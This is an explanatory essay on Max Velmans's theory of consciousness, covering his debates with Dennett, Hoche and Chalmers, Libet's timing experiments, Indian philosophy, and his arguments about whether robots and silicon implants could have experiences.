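From 14 to 28 June 2001, Velmans and Daniel Dennett debated by email how far to trust people's reports of their experiences. Dennett recommends heterophenomenology, a method in which a researcher records what people say about their experiences and treats it as evidence of what they believe, without assuming that the beliefs are true. If a volunteer reports a vivid red patch, the researcher has to explain why the volunteer says and believes this, but leaves open whether there is any red quality in her experience.

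Velmans writes in *Selected publications on consciousness* that Dennett compared belief in the qualities of experience to the old belief that evil spirits cause disease. Velmans replied that scientists, like everyone else, normally assume these qualities are real. He called his alternative critical phenomenology. Its users accept that people can be wrong about their experiences, but they do not start by doubting that the qualities exist.

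In 2007 Velmans argued that his method matches ordinary scientific practice and that Dennett's method, heterophenomenology, mainly serves to protect a reductive philosophy. The second claim is a little unfair, since Dennett presents his method as neutral. In most experiments the two methods would lead a researcher to collect the same reports. They differ over what would count as a complete explanation. Dennett would be satisfied with an account of why people believe they have experiences with certain qualities, whereas Velmans would still want an account of the qualities themselves.

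The German philosopher Hans-Ulrich Hoche criticised Velmans from nearly the opposite direction, also in 2007. Hoche agreed that there is no difference between the experience of an object and the object as experienced, but thought that Velmans understood "the object as experienced" in Kant's sense, as the appearance of some hidden thing. He preferred the approach of Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, who described what people experience while setting aside questions about what lies behind it. Hoche also argued that if the first-person and third-person perspectives are truly complementary, nobody can step outside both to say that they show two aspects of one thing, so Velmans would have to give up his monism.

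In reply, Velmans emphasised his disagreement with Kant, who held that the thing behind appearances is unknowable. Velmans thinks that people can know it, though only partially and uncertainly, through observation and the theories they build on it. This explains why he thinks there is something behind appearances to investigate. It is a weaker answer to Hoche's objection about monism, because observations made from either perspective would also fit other theories of mind and brain.

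### How experiences could affect brains

Velmans returned to the causal paradox in a special issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which also came out as a book in 2003. *How Could Conscious Experiences Affect Brains?* (Velmans, 2002) begins with medical evidence that states of mind affect the body. In one study, dentists' patients had less pain, jaw tightness and swelling after treatment with an impressive ultrasound machine, whether or not it was producing ultrasound. Such results show that expecting treatment can change the body, but not whether the change is caused by the experience itself or only by the brain activity that goes with it.

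He identifies three obstacles to explaining how an experience could have such effects. One is that physical causes seem sufficient to explain everything the brain does. Another is that people are unaware of the processes they supposedly control. A speaker's tongue may change shape twelve times a second without the speaker knowing how. Even when people pause to find the right word, they notice the effort but not the search.

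The third obstacle is timing. Benjamin Libet asked volunteers to flex a wrist or finger whenever they wished, and to note the position of a revolving spot when they first felt the wish. A change in the brain's electrical activity, called the readiness potential, began about 550 milliseconds before the movement and 350 milliseconds before the reported wish. Velmans took this as a sign that the wish, like the movement, results from earlier processing. Libet thought people might still consciously veto the action in the time that remained, but Velmans saw no reason why the decision to veto should not have unconscious causes too. In 2012, however, Aaron Schurger and colleagues showed that random fluctuations in brain activity could produce a similar build-up, so the readiness potential may not mark a decision the brain has already made.

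Velmans's solution is again that experience and brain activity are two aspects of one process, which has the same effects however people describe it. On free will, he argues that a person is their preconscious processing as well as the experience that results from it. A decision that forms before they are aware of it is therefore still their own, and they remain responsible for it. This account will not satisfy people who think that a choice is free only if the chooser makes it consciously.

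### Indian philosophy and the ground of being

The 2002 article drew eight commentaries, including one by the Indian psychologist K. Ramakrishna Rao. Velmans compared his theory with Eastern ones in his reply. *Max Velmans*, a note by the publisher Bokförlaget Stolpe, describes East–West approaches as a more recent focus of his research.

*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Consciousness* (2017) shows the change of emphasis. It reprints ten pieces, including the 1990 paper on the reflexive model, and ends with a 2013 comparison of reflexive monism with Rao's theory and two schools of Indian philosophy. Samkhya is dualist, but unlike Descartes it groups the mind with the body as part of nature and sets pure consciousness apart from both. Advaita Vedanta is nondualist, and its followers hold that a single consciousness is the ultimate reality behind the variety of things.

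In "Is the Universe Conscious? Reflexive Monism and the Ground of Being", a chapter published in 2021, Velmans extended the comparison to cosmopsychism, the view that the universe as a whole has a mind. The "ground of being" is whatever underlies everything that exists. In 2008 he had argued that nature is fundamentally psychophysical, meaning that it has both mental and physical aspects. If that is true of the ground of being, human consciousness develops from something already present in nature rather than from wholly mindless matter.

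Sceptics would question the evidence for this. Experienced meditators describe states of "pure consciousness" with no thoughts, sensations or other contents. Psychologists may learn something from these reports about what human minds can do, but a brain could produce such a state whatever the universe is ultimately made of. It is also hard to think of an observation that would differ if the ground of being were purely physical.

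Velmans's own definitions also present a difficulty. In Velmans and Bright's interview *Understanding Consciousness*, he says that there is no consciousness without phenomenal content, meaning something that the person is conscious of. On that definition, a state of pure consciousness without content is impossible. He mentions Eastern accounts of such states in the same answer, but sets them aside "without dismissing them".

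## Could robots be conscious? How his work came to machines

Velmans wrote his 1963 engineering thesis about creating minds in machines, and he returned to the subject as a psychologist. Chapter 5 of *Understanding Consciousness* is titled "Could robots be conscious?" In the 2009 edition he answers that nobody can tell whether a robot is conscious from its behaviour, or even from a full account of its inner workings. He thinks a robot could have some kind of mind without having any experience.

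### What he grants to functionalism

Velmans accepts that functionalists are right about much of the mind. The same function can be carried out by different materials, as engineers showed when they built early computers from vacuum tubes and later ones from transistors and integrated circuits. He was also impressed by programs such as the Logic Theorist, which Newell, Simon and Shaw wrote in the 1950s. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in Russell and Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*, and its proof of one was shorter than the original.

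Language seemed harder for machines. In 1981 the psychologist Robert Green published sixteen sentences that people can easily pair by meaning. "Once bitten, twice shy", for example, goes with "An unfortunate experience produces a cautious attitude". The two share no words, so a program that combined dictionary meanings by rules of grammar would not match them. Green thought that a machine would have to learn language as a child does, by handling things and growing up in a family, and that a machine that did so would be conscious. Current language models can pair such sentences after learning mainly from text, so the task no longer distinguishes people from machines.

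At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Rodney Brooks and colleagues tried to teach a robot called Cog through contact with the world. Daniel Dennett, a team member, hoped that Cog would learn to talk and to report on its own internal states, which would give people as much reason to think it conscious as they have to think each other conscious. By October 2007, after about twelve years, the project's website listed reaching for objects, imitating nods and playing the drums, but not language. Velmans asked whether even success would have shown that Cog had experiences.

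Velmans took a similar view of John Searle's Chinese Room. Searle imagined sitting in a room and answering questions in Chinese by looking up symbols in a rule book. His answers would make sense to people outside, but he would not understand the Chinese, so he concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Velmans thought this argument was powerful against programs that only manipulate symbols but weaker against robots with senses. The psychologist Stevan Harnad had suggested that a robot could link its symbols to things it detects, so that a robot able to recognise horses and stripes could work out what "zebra" means.

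Velmans allowed that such a robot's symbols might mean something to the robot itself. People aren't conscious of most of the knowledge they hold in memory, so he saw no reason to think that meaning depends on experience. This is a large concession, because it leaves experience as the only thing he thinks a functional account must leave out.

### Where he thinks functionalism fails

Dennett denied that anything was missing. In one of his examples, a person compares, from memory, the green of a billiard table with the green of a Granny Smith apple. People seem to do this by calling up two colours and looking at them. A robot with a camera could make the same comparison using stored values, none of which is green, and Dennett thought brains do much the same. He concluded that neither robots nor people have qualia, the philosophers' term for the qualities of experience.

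Velmans agreed that one can explain the comparison without mentioning how green looks. But something left out of an explanation of behaviour can still exist, and people's main evidence for the qualities of experience is that they have them.

The philosopher Aaron Sloman accepted that these qualities are real but identified them with states of a virtual machine, a system that exists in software running on physical hardware. He thought a machine with the right design could fall in love. If being in love means that one person's thoughts keep returning to another, the machine would need thoughts, an ability to monitor them and only partial control over them. Velmans considered this analysis useful for building machines and understanding people, but still wanted to know why being in such a state should feel like anything.

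Kevin O'Regan and colleagues looked for experience in skilled action. They suggested that the feel of driving a Porsche consists in exercising the skill of driving it, and that seeing red might be a skill too. Velmans objected that people can exercise well-learned skills without being conscious of them. An autopilot can also exercise a pilot's skills, and nobody has explained why flying should feel like something to the autopilot.

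Velmans thought Thomas Metzinger came closer, because Metzinger started from what experience is like. Metzinger proposed that a system has experiences if it contains a model of itself within a model of the world, and if those models carry no information that they are only models. Velmans imagined a robot that had everything Metzinger required, plus a record that its models were models. He found it hard to believe that deleting the few lines of code containing this record would suddenly give the robot experiences. He added that he was convinced his own experiences were representations, yet they had kept their qualities.

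Neither point is decisive. A small deletion can completely change what a program does, and a belief gained from studying psychology may not change the brain's visual model. Metzinger still has to explain why a model that the system cannot recognise as a model should come with experience.

Velmans held to his position in a 2022 commentary on why functional theories cannot account for the existence of experience. It is the latest work in Goldsmiths' *Items Authored/Edited by Velmans, Max*. A theorist might, for instance, describe exactly how the space that people see is organised, and a programmer might build the same organisation into a robot. On Velmans's view, neither would have explained why there is any experience to organise.

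### The hearing aid as evidence

Velmans's most original argument in the chapter comes from his own hearing aid. Suppose a speech therapist says "s" to a deaf child who wears the device. The device lowers the pitch of the sound, so the child hears something more like "sh". To copy it, the child puts the tip of the tongue just behind the teeth, as anyone does to say "s", and hears the same "sh"-like sound again, while the therapist hears an ordinary "s". A real "sh" becomes even more "shooshy", as Velmans puts it, so the child can still tell "sip" from "ship". Unless someone explains how the device works, the child and the therapist may never find out that they hear the sound differently.

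Philosophers had long imagined people who see green where others see red but use the colour words normally, and Velmans could point to working equipment for a similar case in hearing. He concluded that if two people can hear and produce speech equally well while the sounds are different for each of them, then there is more to the qualities of experience than what they allow people to do.

The argument works against behaviourism and any version of functionalism that considers only a system's inputs and outputs. Most functionalists also consider what happens in between. They can say that the sounds differ because the child and the therapist function differently inside, since the child's ear and brain respond to lower frequencies. The equivalence was also an idealisation, since the volunteers in Velmans's first trial still got many consonants wrong with recoding.

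### An implant for blindsight

To answer functionalists who include inner workings in what they mean by function, Velmans needed a case in which those workings stayed the same but experience changed. David Chalmers had argued that this cannot happen. He imagined replacing a person's brain cells one by one with silicon chips that do exactly the same job. Because the chips preserve everything that leads to speech and thought, the person would never notice or report a change. Chalmers concluded that experience depends on how a system functions, not on what it is made of, although he did not think experience is only functioning.

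Velmans (1995), in *The Relation of Consciousness to the Material World*, replied that a difference can exist without anyone noticing it, and that a machine with no experience could not notice the lack. He then proposed an experiment with blindsight patients. In one real case, a patient told horizontal from vertical stripes 30 times out of 30 in the blind part of his visual field, while insisting he could not see them. Such patients have to be persuaded to guess. Velmans suggested that information about the stripes reaches one part of the brain but does not spread to the rest, and that consciousness is closely related to this spreading.

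Surgeons would implant a network of silicon chips that spreads the information normally. The patient could then identify objects in the blind area with confidence, learn from them and respond to them properly.

If the patient still reported seeing nothing there, Velmans would conclude that spreading information is not enough for experience. Experience might also require the chemistry of nerve cells, which silicon lacks, or some other process that the implant had failed to restore. If the patient reported that sight had returned, silicon could at least help produce experience. That would not show that a silicon machine could be conscious, because the rest of the patient's brain would still be living tissue and might be producing the experience.

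Saying "I can see it" is also a brain function, so an implant that restored every function would restore those words, with or without the experience. Velmans avoided this problem by having the implant restore everything except consciousness and the report of it. But a patient who denied seeing anything would then differ functionally from someone with normal sight, so the experiment would test the narrower idea that spreading information is sufficient for consciousness, rather than Chalmers's claim.

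Velmans tried to answer the objection in the 2009 book. Surgeons would replace only the circuits that support the experience of red and green, leaving the systems that produce reports intact. The new circuits would have the same connections to the rest of the brain and exchange the same signals with it. A switch would let the person alternate between neurons and silicon.

| What the person reports with silicon | What this would suggest | What would remain uncertain |
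|---|---|---|
| Red and green look the same as before | Silicon can support colour experience within a living brain | Whether the report is true, since an exact copy would lead to the same words anyway |
| The two colours differ from each other but look unlike any normal colour | The material affects what an experience is like | Whether the silicon really does everything the neurons did |
| There is no colour, but the person can still tell the two apart | Telling colours apart does not require colour experience | Whether the material or an overlooked function is responsible |

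This version has the same problem. If the silicon circuit sends out the same signals as the old one, the systems that produce reports receive the same input and should produce the same words. A different report would mean either that the signals had changed, so the copy was not exact, or that the experience had affected speech without going through the signals. Velmans can hardly choose the second explanation, because he holds that physical causes are enough to explain everything the brain does.

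Velmans complained that Chalmers had made his own claim impossible to refute by counting reports as part of how a system functions. Velmans was right that no report could refute it, but a claim that is hard to test may still be true. The implant would be more useful as a test of imperfect copies. If silicon reproduced all the known functions of a circuit but still changed what people reported, researchers would know they had left out something important about neurons.

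Susan Schneider, who edited the *Companion* with Velmans, later described a similar "chip test" in her book *Artificial You* (2019). Surgeons replace part of the brain with a chip, and the result also depends on the patient's report of whether any experience has disappeared. If a type of chip always failed, Schneider would suspect that it was the wrong material for consciousness. If it worked, a machine made from such chips might be conscious, but not necessarily. The idea of replacing neurons with silicon was already familiar when Velmans wrote, so the similarity is not evidence that he influenced her.

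Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner also proposed a test that doesn't require surgery. They would keep an AI from learning what people have written about consciousness, then question it about ideas that are easy to grasp from experience, such as leaving one's body. Today's language models have learned from a lot of writing about consciousness, so their answers would prove little.

### Continuity and discontinuity

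Velmans's doubts about machines are part of a wider question about which things have experiences. According to discontinuity theories, consciousness appeared only when matter reached a certain stage, and theorists have proposed language, a large or complex brain, and the ability to learn as the turning point. Velmans thinks these theorists confuse the conditions for consciousness with the conditions for particular forms of it. Thinking in words requires language, for example, but it would be absurd to conclude that babies feel no pain because they have no language.

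Velmans also doubts that anyone can draw a line between conscious and non-conscious things without being arbitrary. A frog's visual system seems to respond to only four things, including small moving spots and sudden dimming of the light, and the frog may see only those four. The mimosa plant closes its leaflets when water drops first touch them, stops reacting if the drops continue, and closes them again if a brush touches them. If this simple form of learning were enough for consciousness, the plant would be conscious, and so would many machines.

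According to continuity theories, some form of consciousness accompanies all matter and has become more complex along with it. In *The co-evolution of matter and consciousness*, Velmans (2008) found this the more elegant view, but he left all the options open because nobody knows which conditions are necessary and sufficient for consciousness even in the human brain. The psychologist Arthur Reber thought that consciousness began in cells that had flexible walls and could move. In a commentary on Reber, Velmans called such a sudden appearance a kind of "miracle".

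His preference follows partly from his 1991 argument. If consciousness has no effect that an outside observer could detect, it is hard to see how natural selection could have favoured its sudden appearance. People who do not accept that argument have less reason to prefer continuity. They can point out that water is liquid although no single molecule is. Velmans would answer that physicists can explain liquidity from the behaviour of molecules, but nobody has explained experience this way. Continuity theorists still need to explain how the simple experiences of small pieces of matter could combine into the experience of one person.

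Discontinuity theorists hold that consciousness appears at some turning point, so their answer about robots depends on what that point is. A robot could pass it if it requires a function such as learning, but probably not if it requires living cells. If continuity is true, a robot's material already has some primitive form of consciousness, though the robot as a whole might have no experience of its own, or experience quite unlike a human's.

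Velmans rejected Chalmers's suggestion that even a thermostat might have some very simple experience that goes with its function. A simple thermostat contains a strip of two metals that bends as it warms. People use the bending to control temperature, but Velmans saw no reason to think the strip feels hot or cold. He argued that if function determined experience, a washing machine's experience would depend on what people use it for. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because by function Chalmers meant the pattern of causes and effects inside a system, which is the same whatever people use it for.

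In 1995 Velmans thought it plausible that machines process information without consciousness, since human brains mostly do. But in the same paper he considered the possibility that information in the brain is conscious unless something suppresses it, and that the brain suppresses most of it to avoid being overwhelmed.

### Exchanges with machine-consciousness researchers

Some of the people working on conscious machines took Velmans's criticisms seriously. The philosopher Steve Torrance suggested improvements to the first edition of *Understanding Consciousness*, and in the second Velmans adopted Torrance's distinction between weak and strong machine consciousness. Researchers pursuing the weak kind model what consciousness does, while those pursuing the strong kind want to build machines that have experiences. Velmans cited Stan Franklin as an example of the cautious approach. Franklin wrote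 software that assigned sailors to new posts by email, and he called it functionally conscious but left open whether it experienced anything.

Torrance also wrote a commentary on Velmans's 2002 article, and Ron Chrisley and Sloman wrote another. They had good reason to respond, because Velmans had stated that a non-conscious machine could in principle perform any function the brain performs. According to Velmans, his reply to the commentaries focused on his theory's scientific standing and on how it differed from forms of physicalism that do not reduce the mind to the brain.

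Velmans dealt with machines more directly in 2009. Sloman and Chrisley had argued in 2003 that "consciousness" has no well-defined meaning and refers to a cluster of kinds of information processing, which researchers can understand by designing systems that have them. Velmans answered that they had made the problem easy only by redefining it. They could reply that scientists often have to replace a vague everyday idea with a more precise one. The two sides disagree about whether the everyday idea of experience is that vague, or already clear enough to show that Sloman and Chrisley's account leaves something out.

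Igor Aleksander, an engineer at Imperial College London who built machines with models of themselves and their surroundings, was Velmans's warmest supporter among these researchers. He reviewed the first edition in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, and Routledge quotes him as saying that the book's implications for the field were "quite profound". When Susan Blackmore gave *How Could Conscious Experiences Affect Brains?* an unenthusiastic review in Times Higher Education, accusing Velmans of falling into classic traps, Aleksander wrote to defend it. He considered the accusation unfair to well-developed arguments, and called Velmans and the commentators "doers" who produced original thought.

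Aleksander also wrote the chapter on machine consciousness in the 2007 *Companion*, and Velmans later cited him as one of the builders who had become more careful about their claims. His support shows that an engineer could find Velmans's questions useful and still build the machines, but not that he agreed with Velmans about the limits of functionalism.

### Material and function in 2025 and 2026

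Velmans was writing about Cog and imagined silicon brains, and his arguments don't settle whether any present AI system is conscious. Researchers still disagree over the roles of material and function in consciousness. In a 2025 target article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argued that consciousness probably depends on being alive, and that computation alone is unlikely to produce it. He reasoned that what a brain does may be inseparable from what it is made of, because its cells must constantly keep themselves alive. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel is more sceptical that anyone can settle the matter soon. In *AI and Consciousness* (2026), he expects AI systems that are conscious according to some leading theories and not according to others, with no reliable way to tell which theories are right. Velmans's own conclusion, "we cannot tell", is similar, but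 he based it on the argument that no description from the outside could ever be enough, rather than on a comparison of rival theories.
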